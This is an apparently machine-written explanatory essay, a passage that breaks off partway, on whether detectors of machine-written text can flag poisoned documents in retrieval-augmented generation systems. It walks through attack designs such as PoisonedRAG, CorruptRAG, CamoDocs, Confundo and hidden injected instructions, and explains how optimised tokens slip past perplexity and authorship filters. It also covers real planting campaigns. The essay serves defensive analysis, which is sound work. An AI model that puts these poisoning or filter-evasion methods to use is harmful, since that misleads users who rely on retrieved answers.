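# Detecting machine-written text as a way to find poisoned documents in retrieval systems

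## Background: planted documents and the case for checking who wrote them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that a search program fetches from a document collection, or corpus. The corpus may be an encyclopedia, a company's internal files or a large part of the web. Because the model relies on these passages, anyone who can add text to the corpus can try to change the answers. Security researchers call this poisoning, and in many published attacks a language model writes the planted text. One proposed defence is therefore to run an authorship detector, a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written, over the documents and treat a high score as a sign of poisoning.

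### From a question to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split every article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into separate 100-word chunks, 21 million in all. These chunks, called passages, are the units that the system searches for and returns, and later experiments often use passages of about this length. Part of the method's appeal was that an operator could swap in a newer corpus when the world changed, without changing the language model.

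*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Before any question arrives, the system passes every passage in the corpus through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a long list of numbers (a vector). The encoder is trained to give texts on the same subject similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system encodes it, compares its vector with those of the passages, and returns the k most similar passages, where k is often five or ten. Some systems then use a second, slower model to reorder the candidates, according to the survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The system puts the selected passages and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes its answer. If the passages come from ordinary articles about OpenAI, the answer will be "Sam Altman".

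The system never tests whether a passage is true. The encoder measures how closely a passage matches the subject of the query, and the language model has only the passages and whatever it retained from training.

### How outsiders get text into a corpus

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines poisoning as adding a set of crafted documents to the original knowledge base, so that the system searches the combined set. The attacker doesn't change the retriever or the language model, and therefore needs access only to something the system indexes, not to the system itself.

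Attackers can often get documents into a retrieval system easily. Zou and colleagues list three ways: maliciously editing Wikipedia, posting fake news or whole websites for a crawler to collect, and using an insider with access to a company's private files. They cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, add forums, user uploads and customer-support tickets, all of which deployed systems take in continuously. Mu and colleagues use the term "passive poisoning" for the method that takes the least effort, in which the attacker posts on a public site and waits for the crawler.

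In September 2026, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* described a fraud campaign that plants false customer-service numbers on social networks and on government and university sites so that chatbots will repeat them. Callers reach a call centre that charges far more than the official rates. The security firm that found the campaign counted 374 targeted brands, but according to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, nobody has checked that figure independently.

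### What a poisoned passage has to do

To make the system name Tim Cook as the CEO of OpenAI, an attacker must do more than get a text into the corpus. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that the planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text scores as similar enough to the target question to enter the top k. The generation condition is that, once in the prompt, the text leads the language model to the attacker's answer. They define the generation condition as met when the model gives that answer with the planted text as its only context.

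The two can pull against each other. A bare copy of the question would match it perfectly and contain no answer at all, while a persuasive paragraph about Tim Cook's career might never come up in a search about OpenAI. Zou and colleagues get round this by building the passage from two parts joined end to end, one written for the retriever and one for the language model. In its simplest form the part for the retriever just repeats the question. Five such passages per question were enough to win most of the time, in a corpus of 2,681,468 legitimate texts. (A legitimate passage, here and below, is any passage that no attacker planted, whoever or whatever wrote it.)

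A test on the live web shows that planted documents can meet the retrieval condition without meeting the generation condition. Researchers at Fudan University invented a "Cactus Gravity Protocol", posted articles about it from ordinary accounts on sites that AI search tools often cite, and asked ten such tools about it every day for a week. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, eight of the ten cited the posts. From the day of its first citation, Grok linked to them in 30 of 32 answers and repeated a planted detail in 53% of them. Perplexity linked to them in 13 of 35 answers but repeated no planted detail, so there the posts met only the retrieval condition, at least for the details the researchers tracked. Posts on a subject that people already discuss, whether AI will replace junior programmers, did much worse. Of the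 four tools that search the English-language web, only Perplexity cited them. The researchers changed the subject, the competition and the type of question all at once, so their test cannot confirm that competition for the top k caused the difference, though that is the obvious explanation.

### Where a filter can sit

A defender can inspect passages when documents enter the corpus or after the retriever picks its top k for a question.

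Pathak and Sharma describe the entry point as the earliest place to act and the one that needs the fewest resources. The filter examines each passage once, however many questions follow. But a legitimate passage that it rejects is missing for every later question, and users have no way of noticing. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned a detector to one method of producing poisoned texts. It looked at repetition within a text, among other things, but not at authorship. When they ran it on texts it had not seen before, it wrongly rejected 65 of 320 clean texts, about one in five. In their replay of 300 admissions, the system let in 38 poisoned texts by mistake, and all 38 were still available to the retriever when the test ended. Checking before admission also delayed clean texts, by 0.62 seconds when the checker kept pace and 6.3 seconds when it had a backlog.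 Such delays matter for a news service but hardly at all for an archive.

Some filters check the handful of passages retrieved for each question before the language model generates an answer. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes one that needs no training and no extra calls to the language model. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes two more, which remove suspect texts and try to keep accuracy near that of the unfiltered system. Filtering can require a lot of computation because it is repeated for every question. The filter in *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) drops each retrieved passage in turn and measures how the answer changes, which takes k + 1 runs of the language model for k passages, or six runs for five passages. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) considers asking a language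 model to judge each retrieved snippet, which adds one call per snippet.

A wrong removal after retrieval leaves the passage in the corpus and harms only one answer, but that harm can be serious. If the retriever returns three legitimate passages and two poisoned ones, and the filter drops two of the legitimate ones, the poisoned share of what reaches the model rises from 40% to 67%. Filtering after retrieval can also leave the model with too few passages. When Xu and colleagues hid 30% of a collection at random and applied the check only after the search, with no spare candidates, the system returned 70% of the passages it should have. Fetching four times as many candidates fixed this in their tests but required more work per question.

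Where an authorship detector runs in the pipeline matters less than it does for most filters. Its score depends only on the passage, not on the question, so an operator can compute it once, when the passage enters the corpus, and store it. The operator must still decide whether a high score excludes the passage permanently or only counts against it when a question comes in. Storing the score lets the operator change the threshold later.

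### Counting a detector's errors

An authorship detector gives each passage a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the passage counts as flagged. Imagine a test on 1,000 passages of known origin, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Human-written | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The detection rate is the share of machine-written passages that the detector flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written passages that it flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

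Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. Suppose three machine-written texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human-written ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine-written text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means the detector tends to give human-written texts higher scores. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, two detectors with the same value can differ considerably at the strict threshold an operator would need for a large corpus.

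All three measures concern authorship, not poisoning. If a museum uses a language model to draft an accurate page about its opening hours and the detector flags it, the flag counts as a success in the table, but an operator who deletes the page because of it loses a legitimate passage.

### The argument for checking authorship

The proposal goes back at least to *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), which used a language model to write false articles, planted them in the corpora of question-answering systems, and suggested adding a detector for model-written passages to the system as one remedy. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, studied programs that use the comments under a social-media post to judge whether the post is, say, a rumour or hate speech. An attacker can have a language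 model write comments that make the post look harmless, so Wan and colleagues also proposed screening for machine-written text, in this case among the comments.

Its attraction is easiest to see from the alternative, which is to check whether passages are true. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), whose test poisons came from a language model asked for a short passage in support of a false claim, describes the results as ordinary, well-formed text with falsity as its only defect, and adds that no surface statistic measures falsity. Authorship looks more tractable. A detector needs no reference work to check claims against, and the defender need not guess which questions the attacker has chosen. But a detector of machine-written text only helps against poison if origin and intent go together, and the case for that rests on four premises:

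1. Planted passages are machine-written.
2. Authorship detectors recognise machine-written passages.
3. Legitimate passages are seldom machine-written.
4. Attackers cannot cheaply disguise the origin of their text.

Therefore a flag from an authorship detector points to poison.

The main reason to expect attackers to use language models is cost. An attacker with many target questions needs many documents, and *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* put the cost of a 200-word fake document at one to four US cents in 2023, far below the wage of a human writer. Detectors have to work on passages of about 100 words, written by a model that the defender cannot identify in advance. The premise that people wrote the legitimate passages is a natural one in experiments on the Wikipedia of December 2018, which predates ChatGPT by almost four years. The last premise is that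 the filter still works once attackers learn of it. If an inexpensive rewrite removes the traces that a detector looks for, the filter catches only attackers who don't rewrite their documents.

A little algebra shows how the premises depend on one another. Let *a* be the share of poisoned passages that are machine-written and *b* the same share among legitimate passages; let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, and assume that the detector works equally well on both groups. It then flags a fraction *ad* + (1 − *a*)*f* of the poisoned passages and *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f* of the legitimate ones. Subtract the second from the first and the result is

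(*a* − *b*) × (*d* − *f*).

The first factor depends on who uses language models, and the second on how good the detector is. If either is zero, the detector flags poisoned and legitimate passages equally often, so a flag carries no information about poison. Even a perfect detector is therefore useless in a corpus where legitimate authors use language models as much as attackers do. Attackers can reduce the second factor with little effort by disguising their text, which lowers *d* for their passages, while honest authors, who have no reason to disguise theirs, are still flagged at the same rate. How much a flag should raise an operator's suspicion depends more on the ratio of the two flag rates (the likelihood ratio) than on their difference.

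## Which planted documents are machine-written

The argument for checking authorship assumes that attackers use language models to write the documents they plant. The common phrase "AI disinformation" makes this sound true by definition because it conflates four properties of a document, any of which can occur without the others: a language model wrote it, its claims are false, somebody published it to mislead, and it changes a system's answer.

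### Authorship, falsehood, intent and influence

Checking whether a document is false means comparing its claims with the facts. Checking whether somebody meant to mislead means finding out who put it there and why. Measuring its influence requires an experiment with and without the passage, like the one Kumar and colleagues' filter runs. An authorship detector does none of these. The operator mainly wants to know about intent, since a passage counts as poisoned if an attacker planted or altered it to change the system's answers, even if the attempt fails.

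Some documents planted with hostile intent have almost no influence on the system's answers. Zou and colleagues planted bare copies of their target questions in the corpus of Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries answered from Wikipedia. The copies filled all five places in the search results, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions.

A poisoned passage also need not be false. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can push answers to questions with no agreed answer towards one side, and a passage can do that by stressing some true facts and leaving out others. The paper also suggests that website owners could defend themselves by adding such misleading text to their sites, so that anyone who scrapes them without permission ends up with a system that answers badly. That text is machine-written and changes answers,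 but the owner and the scraper would disagree about whether the intent is hostile.

Some harder cases:

| Document | Machine-written? | False? | Meant to mislead? | Changes the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate museum page drafted by a model | Yes | No | No | Yes, for the better |
| Hoax typed by a person | No | Yes | Yes | If the retriever returns it and the model believes it |
| Person's article in which a model changed one fact | A word or two | One claim | Yes | Only for questions about that fact |
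| Machine translation of a person's propaganda | The wording, not the claims | Often in part | Yes | If the retriever returns it and the model believes it |
| Person's page carrying one hidden instruction | No | An instruction is neither true nor false | Yes, by whoever added it | If the model obeys |

A detector that always identified authorship correctly would still flag an accurate museum page written by a machine and pass a hoax typed by a person.

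The altered article is harder still. Suppose a 100-word passage about a bridge gives its opening year as 1932, and an attacker has a model change this to 1952. The other 99 words are still human-written, and the attacker could have produced the same passage by typing the new year by hand, so nobody can tell from the text whether a model made the change. Attackers can also let the model change more than one word. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* uses four ways of generating misinformation, one of which is to have a model revise a real article.

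When a model translates a person's writing, the person has chosen the claims and the model chooses the words. If a detector flags a translated piece of propaganda, it does so because a model translated the text, not because the text is propaganda, and it should treat a translated weather report much the same way.

A hidden instruction may be on an innocent organisation's page, and all the visible text on that page may be accurate. The attacker only needs to add a sentence that the crawler collects but readers don't notice, such as white text on a white background. A ten-word instruction in a 100-word passage will hardly change a detection score computed over the whole passage, and a person may well have written it anyway.

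### What published attacks leave in the corpus

If planted documents are machine-written anywhere, they should be in laboratory attacks, where researchers have language models at hand and report how they made the documents. Besides Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG and the Confundo attack, two more recent attacks show the range of methods: CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and the attack in *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The table sorts the attacks by what a detector would find in the corpus afterwards. An "optimiser" here is a program that picks tokens (words or pieces of words) for their effect on the retriever, with little or no regard for meaning.

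| Attack | Described by | Text left in the corpus | Whose wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Zou and colleagues | The target question, then about 30 words of false prose | A person's question, GPT-4's prose |
| PoisonedRAG, gradient-optimised | Zou and colleagues | A string of optimised tokens, then the same kind of prose | An optimiser's string, GPT-4's prose |
| Plain instruction injection | Zou and colleagues | A stock sentence dictating the answer | A person's |
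| CorruptRAG, templated | Zhang and colleagues | The target question, then two stock sentences | A person's |
| CorruptRAG, model-refined | Zhang and colleagues | The target question, then a coherent false passage | A person's question, a model's reworking of the template |
| CamoDocs | Jung and colleagues | Accurate prose with some odd tokens, then false prose | A model's, apart from the odd tokens |
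| Confundo | Hu and colleagues | A short, fluent passage set in a harmless-looking document | A specially trained model's, inside anybody's document |
| FlippedRAG | Hu and colleagues | A document with individual words replaced | Mostly that of whoever wrote the document |

PoisonedRAG is the attack that best fits the premise that planted documents are machine-written. In the black-box setting, where the attacker cannot inspect the retriever, each planted passage is the target question followed by a false paragraph that GPT-4 writes. The researchers asked for 30 words and sometimes got more. In their example for the question about OpenAI's CEO, the paragraph is 41 words long and says Tim Cook "decided to embark on a new journey", a style many readers now associate with chatbots. The question is six words long, so GPT-4 wrote about seven-eighths of the passage.

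With five such passages per question, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, and 91% on MS MARCO, whose corpus comes from the web. A program counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply. This could have inflated the figures, but when the researchers read the Natural Questions replies themselves, they judged 98% of the attacks successful.

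Zou and colleagues also planted GPT-4's paragraphs without the question in front, so that the planted text was entirely machine-written. The attack's success rate stayed at 100% on HotpotQA but fell to 69% on Natural Questions and 57% on MS MARCO, where the retriever returned far fewer of the planted passages. On those two collections, a good part of the attack's success therefore came from the question, a few words that no model had written.

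An attacker with a copy of the retriever can replace the question in a planted passage with text that the retriever scores even higher. An optimiser starts from the question and swaps tokens wherever a swap raises the similarity score. Detectors are built to recognise text from a language model, which picks each word to follow plausibly from the words before it. The optimiser does not choose tokens this way, so its output is not machine-written in that sense. The optimisation took about 26 seconds per passage. With the same answering model, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, as before, and slightly less often than before on the other two collections. The researchers suspect that the swaps sometimes disturb the passage's meaning. Passages made only of random-looking characters did worst. The retriever returned nearly all of them, but the system gave the attacker's answer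 1% of the time.

Plain instructions did much better than gibberish, even though no language model helped write them. The researchers wrote one sentence telling the system which answer to give, with blanks for the question and the answer. It succeeded on 62% of the queries from Natural Questions, 71% from MS MARCO and 93% from HotpotQA.

None of the five rival attacks in that comparison used false prose written by a person. The results therefore show that GPT-4's paragraphs work, but not whether a person's would have worked as well. I see no reason in how the attack works why they wouldn't, since neither the retriever nor the answering model checks who wrote a passage.

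Zhang and colleagues plant only one passage per question because they consider five unrealistic. Most of the 50 Natural Questions queries they examined had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five, so five planted passages would displace all the other texts. The templated version uses two stock sentences, one describing the correct answer as outdated and the other describing the attacker's answer as confirmed by the latest data. The researchers wrote both, and one contains a grammatical error that a language model would be unlikely to make.

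The templated version ties the false answer to one question, which gives attackers a reason to use a language model. In the researchers' example, the planted passage claims that we live in the 19th century. A system that repeats this claim when asked what century we live in will still answer "no" when asked whether we are living in the 19th century. GPT-4o-mini can rewrite the same material as a coherent passage that also misleads the system on related questions, though it sometimes restores the correct answer while polishing the text.

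In CamoDocs, Jung and colleagues leave the user's question out of the planted documents and use accurate text on the subject to get them retrieved. They found that a simple comparison between each retrieved text and the question kept the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and plain instructions below 12%. In CamoDocs, a model writes accurate and false drafts, and each planted document combines a piece of an accurate draft with a piece of a false one. An optimiser then replaces some tokens in the accurate piece to make the planted documents less alike to the retriever, while a second check favours replacements that keep the text readable. The false piece stays as the model wrote it. With ten documents per question on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over seven defences.

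Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write poisoned passages. It earned a higher reward for passages that resembled the target question, misled a stand-in system and kept working when the question was reworded or the text cut up. The reward also depended on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model and is low for fluent, predictable text. Fluency helps passages get past filters that look for gibberish, but it may not help against authorship detectors, because many of them treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing.

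The attacker then places the poison inside a longer document. This affects detection because real systems split documents into passages at points the attacker cannot predict. If the poison is 40 words long and each passage holds 100, a passage containing all of the poison also has 60 words from the surrounding document, and a passage containing half of it has 80. The detector therefore receives a mostly human-written passage if a person wrote the surrounding document, and an entirely machine-written one if a model did.

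In the best-known laboratory attacks, a model writes most of the poison. This may not be true of attackers in general, because researchers need many more documents than most attackers do. Jung and colleagues tested 1,000 questions per collection with ten documents each, and 10,000 documents are too many to write by hand. An attacker who cares about a single question needs one short passage by Zhang and colleagues' method, or five by Zou and colleagues', which comes to perhaps 200 words. A person can write that in a quarter of an hour. An attacker with hundreds of targets needs automation, but can fill in a template automatically without using a language model.

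Better filters could make planted documents more likely to be machine-written over time. Jung and colleagues report that a program that looks for unusual vectors can pick out short templates, and that a language model used as a filter rejects explicit instructions. Attackers who face such filters need fluent prose that varies from one passage to the next. Writing the same lie five different ways is tedious for a person, but Zou and colleagues needed fewer than two requests to GPT-4, on average, for each usable passage on Natural Questions.

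### Who wrote the planted pages in known cases

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited, because investigators usually want to know who is behind a page and only sometimes learn how its text was produced.

The clearest case of a planted document written by a human is a page that Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published on his personal website in early 2026. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put Germain first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes writing the article himself. He wrote another about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, and when the interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, Google's summary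 named one of the officers he had invented.

Germain's page was false and influential, but he meant it as a demonstration, and the real colleagues he named had given permission. It worked without a large number of documents or any special wording. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, tried to take the title from him with her own page, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article called it untrue. If he is right, the number of other pages mentioning the claim decided the contest, and an authorship detector does not measure that.

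Language models play a much larger part in CopyCop, a propaganda network that the security company Recorded Future believes is run by Russian operators. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) counted more than 19,000 articles on the network's websites by March 2024. For most of them, the operators took news stories from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and La Croix and had models translate and rewrite them with a political slant. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the instruction the operators had given the model.

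Those 90 articles contain proof that a machine wrote them, but they make up only about 0.5 per cent of the total. For the rest, the analysts infer machine authorship from other traces of machine generation and from circumstantial signs, such as uploads every 60 minutes and photographs taken from the same articles as the text. The inference is reasonable, but an operation that removed such traces would be much harder to classify.

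Besides the rewritten news, CopyCop published a smaller number of articles that the analysts describe as "manually crafted". One claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought Highgrove House, a former residence of King Charles, for £20 million, and one social-media post about it drew more than 250,000 views in 24 hours. By the analysts' account, people wrote the false stories that spread, though models wrote most of the surrounding news.

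The division of labour was still in place a year later. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found at least 300 new websites that year, and concluded that the operators had probably moved to versions of Meta's Llama 3 models that run on their own servers with the safeguards removed. Rewritten news makes an invented newspaper look like a working one until the operators have a fabricated story to place there. Of 35 new sites aimed at American readers, 29 had so far carried only such news. A Moscow organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, probably prepared most of the targeted stories. But a model appears to have rewritten at least one of them, an "exclusive" about Russian plans for retaliation against Ukraine, which ended with the model's remarks about how it had rewritten the text.

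An authorship detector run on these sites would probably score the rewritten news highest and many of the fabrications lower. That would help an operator who wants to keep everything from CopyCop out of the corpus, since the slanted news makes up most of the volume, but for an operator worried about the Highgrove story, the detector would be more likely to flag the articles published alongside it.

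The Pravda network, another Russian operation, shows why automation is poor evidence of machine authorship. VIGINUM (2024), the French government's agency for detecting foreign disinformation, reported that the network's sites produced no original content and instead relayed posts from Russian and pro-Russian social-media accounts, stories from Russian news agencies, and material from the official websites of local institutions. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) described several hundred portals that appeared to be fully automated, reposting videos and translating publications.

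For *A third of their content ends up on Pravda* (2025), the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es followed the 25 Telegram channels that the Pravda network's sites in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque cited most, leaving out channels with direct links to the Kremlin or state media. Over six months, nearly a third of the channels' posts reappeared on Pravda sites, usually within five to ten minutes, which leaves little time for anybody to edit them. The network was still republishing material from sanctioned Russian outlets in 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

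Software publishes the network's posts, but people presumably wrote most of the originals. Some of the Telegram posts may well come from language models. When the network copies a post unchanged, its authorship stays the same. A translated post is harder to classify, as described earlier, because a machine chose the wording of claims that a person made. The Highgrove story reportedly appeared on Pravda sites too, so a corpus can contain the same fabrication both in its author's wording and in machine translation.

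These investigations of CopyCop and Pravda trace where text appeared and how it spread among readers. They do not establish that the text changed a retrieval system's answers. The hot dog joke's influence on answers is therefore better documented than that of either propaganda network. In the customer-service fraud described earlier, the harmful part of each planted document is a telephone number, which has no writing style for a detector to examine.

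The premise therefore holds for most of the prominent laboratory attacks, though not for those that use stock sentences or small alterations to existing text. Outside laboratories, it holds for most of CopyCop's output, fails for Germain's pages, and is doubtful for Pravda's. These cases can't be used to estimate *a*, the share of poisoned passages that are machine-written, because they are only the few that people happened to notice. The machine-written part of CopyCop was discovered largely because its operators forgot to delete their instructions. Anyone who wants to estimate *a* for a particular corpus would have to collect planted documents found without an authorship detector, then establish how each one was written.

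## How detectors decide that a passage is machine-written

When an attacker does use a language model, the filter works only if a detector can identify machine-written text from the passage alone. The passage comes with no record of its origin, so the detector must compute a score from perhaps 100 words. Some detectors measure how closely the wording follows a language model's predictions. Others apply patterns learned from labelled examples, and still others look for a watermark that the generator hid in its output.

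### Measuring how predictable the wording is

A language model processes text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest detector runs a passage *x* of *n* tokens through such a model and averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens that the passage actually contains:

average log-likelihood = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

One detection method averages the log-probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens in a passage. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", that token contributes −0.1 to the sum, while a token with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6. A generator mostly picks tokens that it considers probable, and other language models tend to give them high probabilities too, so the detector treats an average close to zero as a sign of machine writing. Reversing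 the sign of the average gives the log-perplexity. *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written texts that experts then edited, includes this method among its baselines.

Predictability also depends on the subject. *DACTYL* (2025) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply contains words that rarely occur together, so it can have a higher perplexity than a person's paragraph about an ordinary subject.

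DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, gets round this by comparing the passage with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model blanks out a few short stretches and fills them in again, many times over. The score is

log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(altered copy)

If a model wrote the passage, its wording should be close to a local peak of probability, where almost any change makes the text less probable. The method's term for this property is probability curvature, because the surface bends downwards around a peak. People don't choose words for their probability, so changes to a person's passage raise its probability about as often as they lower it. The score is the passage's log-probability minus the average for slightly changed copies of it. If a machine-written passage has a log-probability of −200 and its copies average −215, it scores 15. If a person's passage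 has −260 and its copies average −262, it scores 2. An odd subject lowers the log-probability of both the passage and its copies, so its effect on the score largely cancels out.

DetectGPT needs a separate run of the scoring model for every altered copy of the passage. Fast-DetectGPT (Bao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by considering alternative tokens at each position while leaving the earlier text unchanged. The mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the alternatives' log-probability can be calculated from predictions the model has already made. The score is (log *p*(*x*) − *μ*)/*σ*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model assigns to the original passage. According to *SPADE* (2026), the original version used GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, and its developers now propose a newer pair of Llama 3 models.

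Binoculars, from *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), uses two language models to correct for the subject. It divides the passage's log-perplexity by a quantity called the log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other:

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*₁(*x*ᵢ)

log cross-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ Σ *p*₁(*v*) log *p*₂(*v*)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

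All the probabilities depend on the earlier tokens, and the inner sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) explains that a passage counts as machine-written if its score is below the threshold.

In an invented example, a model's paragraph about Paris has a log-perplexity of 2.15 and a log cross-perplexity of 2.50, so its score, the ratio of the two, is 0.86. The model's paragraph about the capybara has values of 3.44 and 4.00, which also give 0.86. A person's paragraph about Paris has values of 2.45 and 2.50, which give 0.98. Log-perplexity alone would rank the capybara paragraph as the most human of the three, but its ratio is the same as that of the other machine-written paragraph.

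### Fluency filters use the opposite end of the scale

Gibberish filters flag passages with unusually high perplexity, whereas detectors based on average log-likelihood flag passages with unusually low perplexity. The operator could compute each passage's perplexity once and flag the passage if the value is either above an upper threshold or below a lower one.

A passage that joins optimised tokens to a model's prose may pass both a filter that flags high perplexity and one that flags low perplexity. The gradient-optimised version of PoisonedRAG produces passages of this kind. Suppose such a passage has 15 optimised tokens with an average log-perplexity of 8 and 55 tokens of model prose with an average of 2.2. Its overall log-perplexity is (15 × 8 + 55 × 2.2)/70, or about 3.4. If ordinary human passages range from 2.5 to 5, both filters let it through, although a program generated every token.

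The ratio in Binoculars doesn't solve this problem. Optimised tokens raise the log-perplexity sharply because neither model predicts them. The cross-perplexity may not rise as much, because it depends on what the models predict, not on the tokens that follow. The score then rises towards the human range. Scoring the two parts separately would expose both in this example, but scores for such short passages are unreliable.

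### Learning from labelled examples

A trained classifier does not need a theory of how machine text differs from human text. Its developers collect texts of known origin and adjust a neural network until it separates them. The network turns a passage into a vector *h*, and a last layer converts this into a probability:

probability of machine writing = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Training sets the weights *w*, the constant *b* and the network's own parameters so that the result is close to 1 for machine-written examples and close to 0 for human ones. The HC3 detector, an early and freely available classifier, was trained this way on the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, which pairs people's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions.

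Such a network can learn some simple patterns. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in model-edited texts as in human texts, and "consequently" 21 times as often. A classifier that receives the raw text can use such words, but the paper's 14 general measures of style don't include them.

Pangram, a commercial detector that appears in most recent comparisons, is a classifier of this kind. To reduce false positives, its developers say they run a trained model over large collections of human text, add the texts it wrongly flags to the training set, and train again, repeating this for several cycles. The company has also released an open version, built on Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B model, that classifies English text as human, AI-edited or AI-generated.

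A classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how well its training examples match the text it later scores. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, trained a standard RoBERTa network on small numbers of examples. On the DetectRL benchmark, 64 examples were enough for 99% accuracy, compared with about 88% for Binoculars. On RAID, which covers many generators and kinds of text, the same network with the same number of examples reached only 60–70%.

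An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model who wrote the passage. *CrisisFake* (2026), a test on social-media posts about disasters, scores each post by subtracting the model's log-probability for the label "HUMAN" from its log-probability for "AI", rather than using the model's written reply. This approach worked poorly until recently. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to identify both who wrote a document's prose and who supplied its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for the frontier models of late 2026. The newest models had false positive rates near zero and matched trained detectors overall.

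### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a generator adds to its own text as it writes. In one well-known design, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half at every step, then slightly raises the probabilities of the green tokens. Anyone who has the key can recompute the division and count the green tokens, *g*. In unmarked text about half of the *n* tokens are green by chance, which gives the test

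*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

If 91 tokens in a 130-token passage are green, *z* is (91 − 65)/5.7, or about 4.6. Chance alone would produce a value that high only a few times in a million. The test does not depend on the passage's subject or on how a person in the same position would write.

Watermark detection works only on text from generators that embed a watermark and whose developers share a way to check for it. An attacker can choose a generator without a watermark, or run an open model on a private server, as the operators of CopyCop probably do. Honest authors have no reason to avoid a watermarked service, so in a mixed corpus a watermark may well be more common among legitimate passages than among poisoned ones. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that OpenAI has withheld its own tools, saying it was wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI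 to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers.

### How accurate detectors are now

Companies that sell detectors report very low error rates. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that, in Pangram's own benchmarks, version 4 of the detector flags 99.66% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags one human-written text in about 24,000.

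An outside audit in 2025 also favoured Pangram. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write a counterpart to each. Their Amazon reviews average about 80 words, which makes them the part of the test closest in length to a retrieved passage. The ranges cover the four generators:

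| Detector | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 99.5–100% |
| OriginalityAI | 1.7% | 98–100% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 95–99.5% |
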